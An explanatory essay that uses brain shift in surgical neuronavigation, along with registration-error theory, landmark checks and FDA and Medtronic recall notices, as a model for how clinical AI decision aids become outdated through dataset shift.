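# Brain shift in surgical navigation as a model for AI systems that must signal when they are out of date

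## How navigation systems and AI models come to rely on old information

In neuronavigation, a computer tracks a brain surgeon's instruments and shows their position on a scan of the patient's head. Surgeons use it to plan the opening in the skull, to find a tumor below the surface and to judge where the tumor ends, which is difficult by eye because tumor and healthy brain can look almost identical. The scan usually dates from before the operation. Once the surgeon opens the head, the brain sinks, swells and changes shape, but the computer still shows the instruments on the earlier scan. Surgeons have known of this movement, called brain shift, since at least 1986, when a team put small steel balls into the brain before opening the skull and saw them move, as Bayer, Maier and colleagues (2017) recount in *Intraoperative Imaging Modalities and Compensation for Brain Shift in Tumor Resection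 Surgery*.

Many AI systems have a similar problem. A model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate learns from the records of earlier patients, but treatments, laboratory tests and diseases all change after training ends. Its predictions still appear in the same format and look just as precise. Neurosurgery has worked on its version of the problem for about forty years, and its ways of detecting and correcting an outdated picture might serve as a pattern for AI decision aids, meaning software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who must decide. Such software needs a way to signal that conditions have changed since its training. Whether neurosurgery's methods can help depends largely on how each kind of system comes to rely on old information.

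### From the scan to the screen

*Measurement of Intraoperative Brain Surface Deformation Under a Craniotomy* (Maurer, Hill and colleagues, 1998) describes the Acustar navigation system. Before the scans, the surgeon implanted four plastic posts in the outer layer of the patient's skull, spread over both sides of the head. Staff attached a marker to each post, containing a fluid that shows up brightly on both CT and MRI. The patient had the scans the day before surgery or the same morning. Software then found the center of each marker in the images.

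In the operating room, a clamp held the patient's head still. A jointed arm connected the clamp to a reference emitter, a set of infrared lights that a camera system could follow. The emitter defined the coordinates for the operation, so the system could still track positions when staff moved the table or the camera, but it could not detect whether the head had slipped inside the clamp.

Next came registration, the calculation that matches points in the scan to points in the patient. The surgeon touched each marker with the ball tip of a tracked pointer, which gave the computer the same four points twice over: as positions xᵢ in the scan and as positions yᵢ in the room. The computer then looked for the rotation R and the translation t that make this sum as small as possible:

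Σ |R yᵢ + t − xᵢ|²

The fiducial registration error (FRE) is the misfit that remains at the markers. After registration, the computer converted every pointer position y into the scan position R y + t, and the screen showed three slices through the scan that met at that point.

Surgeons today have richer scans, including maps of brain function and nerve fibers, but they work in much the same order. *A Systematic Review on Data-Driven Brain Deformation Modeling for Image-Guided Neurosurgery* (Assis, Galvin and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons typically register the head from anatomical landmarks or points on its surface, sometimes using markers to refine the result. They proceed once the measured error is within a preset range and they have confirmed the alignment.

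### The rigid-body assumption

Six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation, map every point in the head from the operating room to the scan. This works only if the brain keeps its shape and its position relative to the skull after the scan, which is the rigid-body assumption. A rigid alignment implies that every structure rotates and translates identically, as Zappalá, Bennion and colleagues (2021) note in *Full-field MRI measurements of in-vivo positional brain shift*. Bone comes close to moving this way, but brain tissue does not because it is soft.

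Brain shift, then, is any movement or deformation of the brain that breaks the rigid-body assumption. (Gerard, Kersten-Oertel and colleagues (2021), in *Brain Shift in Neuronavigation of Brain Tumors*, word it a little differently and apply the term to any physical, surgical or biological factor that breaks the assumption, so that the cause counts as the shift.)

The error that matters to the surgeon is the target registration error (TRE), the distance between where the system shows a point of surgical interest and where it really is. Suppose the pointer touches a blood vessel at position y in the room, and the same vessel lies at position x in the scan. The TRE is |R y + t − x|. Now suppose the vessel has moved by some displacement u since the scan, from y₀ to y₀ + u. The error becomes

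TRE = |(R y₀ + t − x) + R u|

The part in the inner brackets is ordinary registration error, which would exist even if the brain didn't move. The other part is brain shift, and the rotation leaves its length unchanged. In an earlier clinical trial, the Acustar had an average error of 1.3 mm with MRI, which includes errors in the markers, the tracking and the image. Just before tumor removal, Maurer and colleagues measured an average shift of 5.6 mm, which would remain even with perfect markers and a perfect camera. Together, these give a TRE between 4.3 mm, if the two errors point in opposite directions, and 6.9 mm, if they point in the same direction.

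### Why the brain moves, and how far

Inside a closed skull, cerebrospinal fluid supports the brain. When the surgeon cuts through the dura, the tough membrane under the bone, pressure falls, fluid escapes and the brain tends to sag under its own weight. Surgeons also use mannitol to draw water out of the brain and dexamethasone to reduce swelling, and both drugs can deform the tissue. Retractors push the brain aside. Tissue may also swell during the operation, and removing a tumor leaves a cavity whose walls can fall in or expand.

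The brain moves slightly even when the skull is intact. Zappalá and colleagues scanned eleven healthy young adults face down and then face up, and found average displacements of 0.52 to 0.77 mm at structures that surgeons target. These shifts are a fair part of the 1 to 2 mm accuracy that procedures such as deep brain stimulation require, but they are much smaller than the shifts that occur once the skull is open.

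The study by Maurer and colleagues is still one of the clearest on the first stage of surgery. The 21 patients were awake while surgeons mapped areas for speech, movement and sensation, so the team could measure the brain twice before removing any tumor. Each time, the surgeon touched several dozen points on the surface, and the computer calculated how far each lay from the nearest point of the same surface in the MRI scan. The team left out two patients because their heads had moved by more than 1.5 mm since registration. In the other 19, the dura had sunk by an average of 1.2 mm. The brain surface had sunk by an average of 4.4 mm soon after the dura was opened, and by 5.6 mm about 45 minutes later. Some areas moved much further. The most displaced tenth of the points had moved by more than 10 mm in 7 of the 19 patients at the first measurement, and in 10 at the second. These distances are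 lower bounds, because the nearest point on the old surface is not always where the touched point started.

Resection makes the shift larger and less regular. Bayer and colleagues give 23.8 mm as a high value after tumor removal. That number comes from *Quantification of, visualization of, and compensation for brain shift* (Nimsky and colleagues, 2000), which reported shifts of up to 24 mm at the brain surface in a study of 64 patients imaged with an MRI scanner in the operating theater. In 66 percent of cases, the deep margin of the tumor had moved by more than 3 mm, which may matter more to a surgeon. At the bottom of a cavity, with tumor on one side and working brain on the other, there may be little to see that would reveal such an error.

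Shifts can exceed 24 mm. In *Serial Intraoperative MR Imaging of Brain Shift*, Nabavi, Black and colleagues (2001) scanned 25 patients at least four times each during surgery and found surface shifts of up to 5 cm with large tumors. For each patient, they took the largest shift anywhere on the exposed hemisphere. The table gives the averages of those maxima in millimeters.

| Tumor volume | Patients | After opening the dura | After resection | After closing the dura |
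|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 ml | 6 | 12.7 | 21.1 | 11.6 |
| 15 to 40 ml | 13 | 15.8 | 23.8 | 12.7 |
| 40 ml or more | 6 | 19.0 | 37.6 | 11.8 |

The figures for the opened dura are about three to four times the 4.4 mm reported by Maurer and colleagues, and much of the gap probably comes from how each team measured the shift. Maurer and colleagues averaged over many points under the opening in the skull, while the larger figures are for the worst point in a wider area. "A few millimeters on opening the dura" therefore describes a typical point fairly well but understates the shift at the worst one.

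The last column is surprising because much of the surface had come back by the time the surgeon closed the dura. The motion also differed between patients. The surface sank in 20 of the 25, bulged outward at first in 4, and did not move detectably in one, who had previously had radiation treatment. In one woman, tissue below the tumor rose into the cavity during the resection. Seventy-five minutes later, it had fallen back and was pressing on the fluid-filled ventricle beneath, although nobody had touched it in the meantime. Nabavi and colleagues call the image on a navigation screen a "progressively outdated representation" of the anatomy, but their data show that its error can shrink or change direction as well as grow. The age of a scan is therefore a poor guide to how wrong it is at a given moment.

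The error also varies across the brain. *Investigation of intraoperative brain deformation* (1998), an MRI study by Maurer's group, found very little deformation of the midline or the opposite hemisphere, whatever the procedure. On the operated side, movement was mostly confined to tissue within 1 cm of the lesion or above the surgical site. Nabavi and colleagues also found little deformation at the midline for small, superficial tumors, but they saw it reach across the midline in other cases. A navigation display may therefore be nearly right at the midline and more than a centimeter off at the surface at the same time.

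If the brain simply sank, a surgeon could allow for it by imagining everything a little lower. The measured directions do not permit this. Bayer and colleagues report an average angle of 60° between the main direction of shift and gravity, with a maximum of 88°, and attribute the numbers to Letteboer, Willems and colleagues (2005), in *Brain shift estimation in image-guided neurosurgery using 3-D ultrasound*. The abstract of that study of twelve patients gives distances instead of angles, but the two can be compared. Before the dura was open, the shift averaged 3.0 mm along the direction of gravity and 3.9 mm across it. Opening the dura added 0.2 mm and 1.4 mm. The totals, 3.2 mm along and 5.3 mm across, correspond to an angle of about 59°. (A ratio of averages need not equal an average of angles, so this is only a rough check.)

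Two other teams saw the brain sink, and their methods partly explain the different result. Nabavi and colleagues measured surface shift only along the direction of gravity, and Maurer and colleagues measured it only at right angles to the brain surface, so neither team could detect a sideways slide. The ultrasound figures are also limited, because most of the displacement was there before the dura was opened and some of it may be ordinary registration error.

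Knowing the causes of shift is also not enough to predict its size in millimeters for a given patient. Maurer and colleagues studied 19 patients and found no link between shift and the patient's age, the size of the skull opening, the dose of mannitol, or several other quantities. Nimsky and colleagues, with three times as many patients and measurements that extended into the resection, found that the size of the opening did influence shift, as did tissue type, patient position, the volume removed, and whether the surgeon had opened a ventricle. Nineteen patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so the larger study deserves more weight here.

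### Dataset shift

The corresponding term in AI is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), reserves the term for mismatches that make a model perform worse. The wider definition is more useful for a comparison with surgery because it separates the question of whether something has changed from the question of whether the change does any harm.

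The letter sorts its examples by cause, into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behavior. Statisticians more often sort such cases by what has changed in the data. If x is the information a model receives about a patient and y is the outcome it predicts, the model learns from past cases an estimate of P(y | x), the probability of the outcome given the information. This can go wrong in three ways.

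**The inputs change.** The model starts to receive values of x that were rare or absent in training. Nestor and colleagues studied a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. It worked until the hospital replaced its record software, when its accuracy dropped suddenly. The model could fail without any change in the patients because, as the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* explains, the new software recorded even identical measurements in a subtly different way.

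**The frequency of the outcome changes.** Zech and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that they did poorly at outside hospitals with different rates of pneumonia. The difference in rates is one reason to expect this. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without. In a hospital where 30 percent of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 77 percent chance of having it. Where only 3 percent have it, the chance is 20 percent. The disease looks the same on X-rays in both hospitals, but a model that learned the 77 percent figure in the first will raise far too many alarms in the second.

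**The relation between inputs and outcome changes.** Pate and colleagues found that predictions of cardiovascular risk in England drifted away from the rates of disease that followed. The best explanation was the spread of statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Patients with the same readings now had a lower risk than before. The COVID-19 pandemic changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis in a similar way, but much faster.

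Real cases seldom fall under just one heading. The supplement also describes a model by Badgeley and colleagues for finding hip fractures, which relied heavily on clues such as the make of the X-ray machine. When the researchers compared patients whose images matched on those clues, the model did significantly worse. For such a model, a new machine both changes the input and breaks the accidental relation between machines and fractures that its predictions depended on.

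### Stale input and stale training data

Brain shift and dataset shift are both mismatches between stored information and the present, but they involve different kinds of stored information.

An old scan is stale input, meaning out-of-date information about the present case. It shows the patient's own vessels and tumor, and it was correct when it was made. All the brain shift since then comes from what has happened to that one brain, mostly within a few hours and largely through the surgical team's work. For tissue that remains, the error is the displacement from its old position to its new one, which a new image of the same brain can in principle measure.

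Stale training data are out-of-date general information from which a model learned its rules. Ji, Alaa and Sontag, in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, point out that most models for predicting clinical outcomes are developed from historical data, and that performance may suffer even if a hospital starts using the model soon afterward. The data may also never have fitted the patient being treated, because they describe other people. Norgeot and colleagues built a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes that had an AUROC of 0.91 at the university hospital where they developed it, but 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) The age of the data need not have contributed to this drop, since the model was applied to a different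 group of patients from the one it learned from.

The remedies therefore differ. New blood tests won't correct a cardiovascular model that predates statins, because it will apply the same old rule to the new results. Its developers have to recalibrate or retrain it on many recent patients whose outcomes are known. The errors are also measured differently. A TRE is the error at a single point in a single patient, and the surgeon can sometimes measure it during the operation. Miscalibration has to be measured across a group of patients, because a prediction of a 20 percent risk of a heart attack is not necessarily wrong if the patient then has one.

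The AI failures most like brain shift are those in which the rules are sound but the facts about the present case are old. A drug-dosing program has this problem if it works from last week's kidney test for a patient whose kidneys failed overnight. So does a software agent that edits a document from a copy it loaded before a colleague changed the original. A language model that names a former officeholder as the current one, because its training ended before the election, has the other problem. The statin and sepsis cases are also of this second kind. The surgical equivalent would be an operation guided by an atlas drawn long ago from other people's brains. The arthritis model at the safety-net hospital is like an atlas of the wrong people.

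The intensive-care model fits neither description well. Its inputs were current and its medical rules had not aged, but the recorded numbers no longer corresponded correctly to the patient. In navigation, the closest match is a slip of the head in the clamp, like the movement that led Maurer and colleagues to exclude two of their patients. The scan still shows the brain accurately, but the computer is reading it at the wrong place. The repairs are also similar. A surgeon can register the head again without a new scan, and Nestor and colleagues restored their model's performance across the two record systems by changing how the data went in.

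Some surgical navigation systems try to correct for brain shift by calculating how the tissue must have deformed. Assis and colleagues note that the stiffness values in these calculations usually come from studies of populations. A display corrected this way relies on general rules learned from other people as well as an old picture of the patient, and either may be wrong.

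## Why the accuracy figure on the navigation screen does not show brain shift

After registration, many navigation systems display an accuracy figure in millimeters, sometimes to the hundredth. This figure usually measures how well the markers in the scan line up with the markers on the patient, though a surgeon could easily mistake it for the error at the tumor. Movement of the brain after registration cannot change the figure.

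### What the figure measures

Neither the surgeon with the pointer nor the software searching the scan finds the exact center of a marker. The distance by which they miss is the fiducial localization error (FLE). Nobody can measure it directly during an operation, because nobody knows exactly where the center is. The computer can, however, measure the FRE, the misfit left at the markers after registration. For N markers, it is the root mean square of the remaining distances:

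FRE² = (1/N) Σ |R yᵢ + t − xᵢ|²

*Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck* describes the FRE as the only indicator of accuracy available during registration. This may be why manufacturers show it, or a similar figure, on the screen.

The mathematics that connects these errors came out of the Acustar project, which J. Michael Fitzpatrick and the surgeon Robert Maciunas began at Vanderbilt University in 1988. The team could minimize the FRE but had no way to work out the TRE from it. Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, supplied the first derivation. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, gives the two main results as follows, with angle brackets for an average over many registrations:

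⟨FRE²⟩ = (1 − 2/N) ⟨FLE²⟩

⟨TRE²⟩ ≈ (⟨FLE²⟩ / N) × [1 + ⅓ (d₁²/f₁² + d₂²/f₂² + d₃²/f₃²)]

The first formula follows from counting coordinates. N markers have 3N coordinates, each with some error, and a rigid registration has six numbers to adjust. The computer uses those six to cancel as much of the misfit as it can, which leaves 3N − 6 parts of the squared error out of 3N, or a fraction of 1 − 2/N. With four markers, the FRE leaves out half of the squared error. That half still makes navigation less accurate, because the computer canceled it by shifting and tilting the whole scan relative to the patient.

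The second formula gives the size of that harm at a chosen target. The numbered axes are the principal axes of the markers, three perpendicular lines through their center that follow the directions in which they are most and least spread out. The target lies at a distance dₖ from axis k, and fₖ is the root mean square distance of the markers from the same axis. A small tilt about an axis affects a distant target much more than a close one, and widely spread markers keep the tilt small.

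Suppose that four markers sit at the corners of a square with 7 cm sides, and that the target is 7 cm straight below the center. Two of the axes lie in the square, parallel to its sides, and the third runs down through the target. The target is 7 cm from each of the first two axes and the markers are 3.5 cm from them, so both ratios are 2. The third ratio is 0. If the FLE is 2 mm, then

FRE = √(½ × 2²) ≈ 1.4 mm

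TRE = √((2²/4) × (1 + (4 + 4 + 0)/3)) ≈ 1.9 mm

Now the surgeon opens the dura and the target moves by 8 mm. Registration error is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so on average the squares of the two errors add, and the error at the target becomes √(1.9² + 8²), or about 8.2 mm. The FRE is still 1.4 mm because the computer calculated it before the brain moved. If the surgeon touched all four markers again, the FRE would again be about 1.4 mm, because the markers are on the head and the brain has moved underneath them.

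A bad arrangement of markers can cause as much error even without brain shift. If the square becomes a strip 7 cm long and 1 cm wide, the ratios are 14, 2 and 0, and the TRE at the same target rises to 8.2 mm. The expected FRE doesn't change, because the first formula doesn't include the markers' positions. Fitzpatrick and West published the TRE formula for surgeons in 2001. In a published comment on their article, the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett wrote of "the true blur of error behind these slick facades". Fitzpatrick and West advised surgeons to use more markers, spread them widely, avoid placing them in a line and center them on the target.

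As the 8 mm shift illustrates, any measure of fit to the data used at set-up cannot reflect a later change, however good the fit was. Developers normally test AI models on cases they kept out of training. This is a fairer test than the FRE, which uses the same markers for both the fit and the check, but the score still describes only the data of that time and place. The rheumatoid arthritis model's high score at the university hospital, for instance, did not show how much worse the model would do at the safety-net hospital. A model may compute a new confidence score for each prediction, but it does so with rules learned from the same old data.

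### Why a low figure does not mean a small error

Even without brain shift, the FRE does not show how well registration went in a particular patient. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proved that, for a given system with a given level of FLE, a lower FRE than usual implies nothing about whether the TRE is also lower than usual. If the FRE is usually 1.4 mm and today it is 0.8 mm, the difference does not make it safer for the surgeon to cut a little closer to an artery.

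The same count of coordinates helps to explain why. Six components of the marker error shift and tilt the scan, which produces the TRE. The remaining components produce the FRE. If the marker errors are random, independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in every direction, the two groups are statistically independent, so the FRE cannot be used to predict the TRE. The proof holds to first order, ignoring terms that are tiny when the marker errors are small compared with the distances between markers, so Fitzpatrick also simulated the exact problem. In 100,000 registrations with four markers on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm, the correlation between FRE and TRE was 0.004.

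The formulas give only averages, and individual registrations vary widely around them. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) extended the theory to cover this variation. With the square of markers and normally distributed errors, the FRE would fall between about 0.7 and 2 mm in nine registrations out of ten. The TRE would be under 1 mm in roughly a fifth of all registrations and over 3 mm in about one in thirteen. A surgeon who saw an FRE of 0.7 mm one day and 2 mm the next would have no reason to expect the first registration to be more accurate.

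Fitzpatrick suggests that FRE seems to predict TRE because people mix results from different systems. He plotted simulated registrations with FLEs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm. Within each group there was no relation between FRE and TRE, but with all four on one graph, the two errors rose together, because a system with less precise marker measurements has a larger FRE and a larger TRE on average. A hospital can therefore average FRE² over many registrations, multiply by N/(N − 2) to estimate FLE², and put the result into the TRE formula. Its surgeons then know what error to expect from the system in general, but not the error in a particular registration.

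*Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery* (Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues, 2009) compared fiducial registration error (FRE) with target registration error (TRE) in real operations. A neurosurgeon had located landmarks on both the MRI scans and the heads of twelve patients. The researchers repeatedly set one landmark aside as the target and used the others to register the head to the scan, which gave 612 combinations. The average FRE (3.9 mm) was close to the average TRE (4.1 mm), but across individual cases the correlation was only 0.19, and the two figures differed by as much as 5.5 mm. Estimates from Fitzpatrick's TRE formula correlated somewhat better with the measured TRE, at 0.37, but their largest error was 7.3 mm.

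The TRE formula did much worse here than in West and Fitzpatrick's *Point-based rigid registration* (2000), where the theoretical values were good predictors of the errors observed in images from 86 patients. Much of the difference is probably due to the kind of point used. West and Fitzpatrick used markers implanted in the skull, which tend to have small and equal localization errors. The Jerusalem group found that the FLE varied considerably, from 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patient alone, and the simple formula does not account for that variation.

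Real marker errors may not be normally distributed, but the FRE is largely uninformative about the TRE even then. In *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, Shamir and Joskowicz (2011) proved that FRE and TRE are uncorrelated for whole classes of realistic marker error, whatever the distribution of the error's size, the layout of the markers or the position of the target. In simulations on clinical data, the correlation was also low for errors that nearly fit these classes.

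Commercial systems don't always display the plain FRE, and the estimate they show instead might be better. Mongen and Willems (2019), in *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, tested the estimate shown by two models of the StealthStation, a widely used system. They stuck an extra marker on the scalp near the planned opening, left it out of the registration and measured the error there. In seven patients, the displayed estimate accounted for 4 percent of the variation in the true error, about the same as the FRE in the Jerusalem study. The result fits the theory, though seven patients are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

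The same study also looked at surface matching, in which the surgeon records points on the scalp and the computer fits them to the skin in the scan. *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* describes this as the current standard method. The average error at the extra marker was 5.35 mm with surface matching and 2.49 mm with adhesive markers. Some systems then show the pointer's distance from the skin in the scan. Mongen and Willems point out that this distance shows the error in only one direction. A point can slide a long way along the scalp and still lie on the skin.

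### What a high figure can reveal

An FRE far above the usual range still suggests that a marker has moved or that the equipment is faulty, and Fitzpatrick advises surgeons not to trust the system in that case. This is consistent with his proof, which covers only ordinary random error in a working system. If someone knocked one of the four markers in the square 10 mm out of place, the FRE would typically rise from 1.4 mm to between 3 and 4 mm, depending on the direction, and ordinary error would rarely produce such a value. A very low FRE is no more informative than a normal one.

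A fault that affects all the markers equally would escape this check. If every recorded position is 3 mm too far to the left, the computer shifts the scan by 3 mm and the markers fit as well as before. Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, give a badly calibrated pointer as one possible cause. They added a shared error to about 200 simulated registrations and found that the average TRE was higher while the FRE stayed similar. (Their shared error was at most half a pixel in each direction, much smaller than most of the random errors, so part of the rise may be chance. The argument does not depend on it.)

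The misfit at a single marker is even easier to misread. Fitzpatrick's team had shown in 1998 that registration is generally least accurate near the markers that line up best. A marker far from the others strongly affects the fit, so the computer turns the scan to follow that marker's error, leaving little misfit there. The StealthStation labels the marker with the largest misfit "Marginal", which may tempt a surgeon to drop it and register again. When Fitzpatrick simulated this 1,000 times, dropping the worst marker lowered the average FRE but raised the average TRE. He has no general proof that dropping it is a mistake, but every simulation has suggested that it is. If a marker looks wrong, touching it again is safer than dropping it.

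### Accuracy lost before the brain moves

Other errors besides brain shift also build up after registration. In *The silent loss of neuronavigation accuracy*, Stieglitz, Fichtner and colleagues (2013) followed 55 consecutive patients, using two navigation systems and a specially prepared head holder. The initial error, measured at the nasion (the dip at the top of the nose), averaged 2.9 mm with a standard deviation of 3.3 mm, so some operations began with a much larger error. After the patient was draped and at set stages of the surgery, the team touched reference points on the head holder and skull and recorded how far the display was off.

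Attaching the sterile drapes reduced navigation accuracy by an average of 2.7 mm, measured at the head holder. At the skull, placing the skin retractors reduced it by 1.2 mm, cutting the bone by 1.0 mm, and fitting a halo ring, which supports instruments around the opening, by 0.5 mm. The overall loss grew from 1.3 mm after 30 minutes to 4.4 mm after five and a half hours.

Brain shift does not explain these losses of accuracy, because the brain can sink by a centimeter without moving a mark on the skull or on the metal clamp. The loss must come from the equipment or from the way the head sits in it. For the drapes, the head is also an unlikely cause, because the error appeared at a point on the holder itself. A disturbed reference emitter could cause it. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* also separates the two problems, with drapes, retractors and similar steps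 mainly disturbing the match between patient and scan before the surgeon opens the dura, and brain shift adding to the error afterward.

Stieglitz, Morawietz and colleagues (2014) tested whether the slow loss of accuracy came from the head slipping in its clamp, the obvious explanation. In *Modification of the Mayfield headholder frame to enhance neuronavigation accuracy*, they fixed the navigation reference directly to the pins that press on the skull. In ten patients, the average error still grew from 2.87 mm at the start to 5.52 mm after six hours, no better than with the standard holder. They concluded that the cause lay elsewhere in the system but did not find it.

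Accuracy does not always fall this much. In the control group of *Study on the clinical application of pulsed DC magnetic technology*, the average error at a point on the bone was 0.79 mm just before the dura was opened and 1.45 mm at the end of the operation, about two and a half hours after registration. The 4.4 mm figure therefore applies to particular equipment in long operations, and another hospital would need to measure its own.

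An operation could have all three errors: 1.9 mm from registration, 4.4 mm from the equipment and 8 mm from brain shift. Together they would come to about 9 mm if their directions were unrelated, or 14 mm if they all pointed the same way. The FRE on the screen would be 1.4 mm in either case. The surgeon could detect the equipment error by touching a known point on the skull, but would need a landmark on the brain itself to detect brain shift.

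## Checking the display against the patient

Because the accuracy figure cannot show that the brain has moved, surgeons have to compare the display with the patient. In the usual method, the landmark check, the surgeon touches a recognizable structure with the tracked pointer and sees whether the screen shows the pointer on the same structure in the scan. If the pointer rests on the bridge of the nose and the screen shows it 5 mm in front of the face, the system is wrong by about 5 mm there, whatever the cause.

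### Choosing the landmarks

The result of the check depends on which landmarks the surgeon touches. Brainlab (2013), a German manufacturer, sent a safety notice to hospitals that used its cranial navigation system, advising surgeons to check places that played no part in the registration. The nasion and the outer corners of the eyes are traditional landmarks, but in surface matching the computer has just fitted the scan to the skin around them, so they can match deceptively well. Brainlab recommended the small flap in front of the ear canal, the bump at the back of the skull, the point on top where the skull's plates meet, and the upper teeth.

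The landmarks should also be far apart, because a rotation may not show at a single landmark. If the scan is rotated 1° about the nose, the nose still matches, but a point 15 cm away is off by 2.6 mm.

Surgeons need to check more than once, because accuracy can fall as soon as staff attach the drapes. Brainlab told surgeons to draw a pen mark near the planned incision and touch it before and after draping. It also told them to check again after drilling or opening the skull, after a biopsy or resection, and whenever the software displayed a reminder. The company suggested recording at least four landmarks that would stay within reach. If someone knocked the reference star, the set of reflective balls that marks the position of the head, the software could then use those landmarks to restore the registration.

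### What touching bone can miss

Brainlab wanted surgeons to check accuracy during the operation on bone or the recorded landmarks, not on brain tissue, because brain shift or resection might have changed it since the scan. This makes sense as a test of the equipment, since a mismatch on the brain surface could come from the registration, the equipment or the brain itself. A surgeon who mistook brain shift for a registration error and registered again to fit the surface would misalign everything that had not moved.

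But a check on bone tests only the link between the scan and the skull. In the earlier example, the errors were 1.9 mm from registration, 4.4 mm from the equipment and 8 mm from brain shift. If the first two are the same at the skull as at the tumor, touching the skull would typically reveal an error of about 5 mm. The surgeon could register again and reduce it to about 2 mm, which would look like a success, but the tumor would still be about 8 mm from where the screen showed it.

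To check for brain shift, the surgeon can touch the pointer to a bony landmark and then to a blood vessel on the brain surface. If the pointer's position on the display matches the bone but not the vessel, the brain has probably moved at that spot. Deeper tissue may have moved by a different amount or in a different direction, and the surgeon cannot touch it with the pointer until the resection reaches it.

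Hospitals can check an AI model in a similar way, by running it on past patients whose outcomes they know. If new record software distorts the model's inputs, as happened with the intensive-care model, passing the old cases through that software will produce worse predictions and reveal the fault. The same test would miss the effect of statins on cardiovascular risk, because the old patients' readings and outcomes stay fixed, like the skull. To detect a change in medicine, the hospital needs recent patients with known outcomes, which are the equivalent of a landmark on the brain.

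### The FDA's advice and its stop rule

In June 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised surgeons using any brand of navigation system to repeat the landmark check throughout an operation. The advice appeared in *Class 1 Recall* (2017), a safety communication that, despite its heading, recalled no product. It concerned frameless systems, the common type, which track the patient and instruments without a rigid frame around the head.

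The FDA knew of navigation errors that had led to deaths, to serious or life-threatening injuries, and to inaccurate, prolonged or abandoned operations. It gave no numbers, so its communication doesn't show how often such harm occurs. The agency had not found any one system to be riskier than the others, and it still believed the benefits of navigation outweighed the risks.

It sorted the causes into six groups but did not state which ones a landmark check would catch. The answers in the last column follow from how the check works.

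| Group of causes | The FDA's examples | Would touching bone reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | Software anomalies, damaged or defective parts | Yes, if the fault changes where the pointer appears on the scan |
| System complexity | Mistakes in entering data, setting up or operating the system | Often, if the mistake affects registration or tracking |
| Compatibility | Accessories that do not suit the system | Only if the surgeon touches the bone with that accessory |
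| Anatomical complexity | Brain shift, deformation from resection, movement of the spine | Not for the brain; for the spine, yes, if the surgeon touches the bone that moved |
| Registration and tracking | Poor registration, movement of the markers or the reference | Yes, if the landmarks are far enough apart |
| Image quality | Low resolution, incomplete images | Sometimes, though a poor image also makes the landmark harder to find |

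For brain shift, the FDA therefore recommended that surgeons who suspect an error confirm the instrument's position with intraoperative imaging or continue without navigation. It also recommended attaching the patient tracker to a rigid structure as close as possible to the target, although this cannot help if the target itself moves.

The FDA also told surgeons who see a registration error estimate to proceed only if the number meets their clinical requirements. This advice is weaker, because an acceptable number gives little assurance about the error at the tumor.

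In its communication, the FDA also advises surgeons not to rely on the system if it does not appear accurate despite troubleshooting, such as a reset. They do not need to find the cause first, which matters during an operation because the fault could lie in any of six areas. The FDA set no limit in millimeters, so each surgeon has to decide what counts as inaccurate. This is reasonable, because a 3 mm error may be harmless when a surgeon is planning the opening in the skull but dangerous beside an artery. The rule also depends on somebody noticing the error. A surgeon who checks only bone could follow the rule and keep using a display that brain shift has made wrong.

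### When two parts of the display disagree

Some faults make only part of the display wrong while the tracking still works. In a brain biopsy, the surgeon pushes a needle along a planned path to take a sample of tissue. Two models of Medtronic's StealthStation, the S7 and i7, showed the needle tip's position as crosshairs on slices of the scan, as a distance to the target, and as a drawing of the needle on a depth gauge. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2021) warned hospitals that the gauge could stop matching the other two.

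The fault arose after the surgeon locked the planned path, switched off the view containing the gauge, clicked on the scan to move the crosshairs, and then brought the view back. The second and third steps could also come in the opposite order. From then on, the gauge could show the needle's tip in the wrong place, and a surgeon who trusted it might stop too early or push the needle too deep.

Medtronic had received four complaints of inaccuracy since January 2019 and had confirmed that this fault caused one of them. None involved a reported injury. The FDA still put the recall in its most serious class, because a misplaced needle can cause a fatal hemorrhage. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Stealthstation System w/ Stealthstation Cranial Software* (2021) covers 2,587 systems worldwide and attributes the fault to the software's design.

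A landmark check would have missed this fault because registration and tracking both worked, so a needle that touched the skull would have appeared in the right place on the scan. The surgeon had to compare the gauge with the crosshairs and the distance. If the gauge disagreed, the surgeon was to block the camera's view of the needle or the reference until the status turned red, unblock it, refresh the view, and confirm that everything matched. Medtronic supplied a warning placard for each machine until it could fix the software. It also told surgeons always to use the needle's mechanical depth stop, which works whatever the screen shows.

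Disagreement of this kind is a useful warning. The gauge and the crosshairs are supposed to show the same needle tip, so if they differ, at least one must be wrong, and software could compare them automatically. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the display is right. After brain shift, the gauge, the crosshairs and the distance would all agree and still be wrong about the tumor, because all three depend on the same old scan.

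The gauge failed again in a later version of the software. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Stealthstation S7 Cranial Software Version 3.1.4* (2023) records that Medtronic now told surgeons not to use the gauge at all. For tumor resections, shunt placements and deep brain stimulation, it also told them to ignore the displayed distance to the target. In 2021, surgeons doing biopsies were supposed to check the gauge against two things, one of which was that distance.

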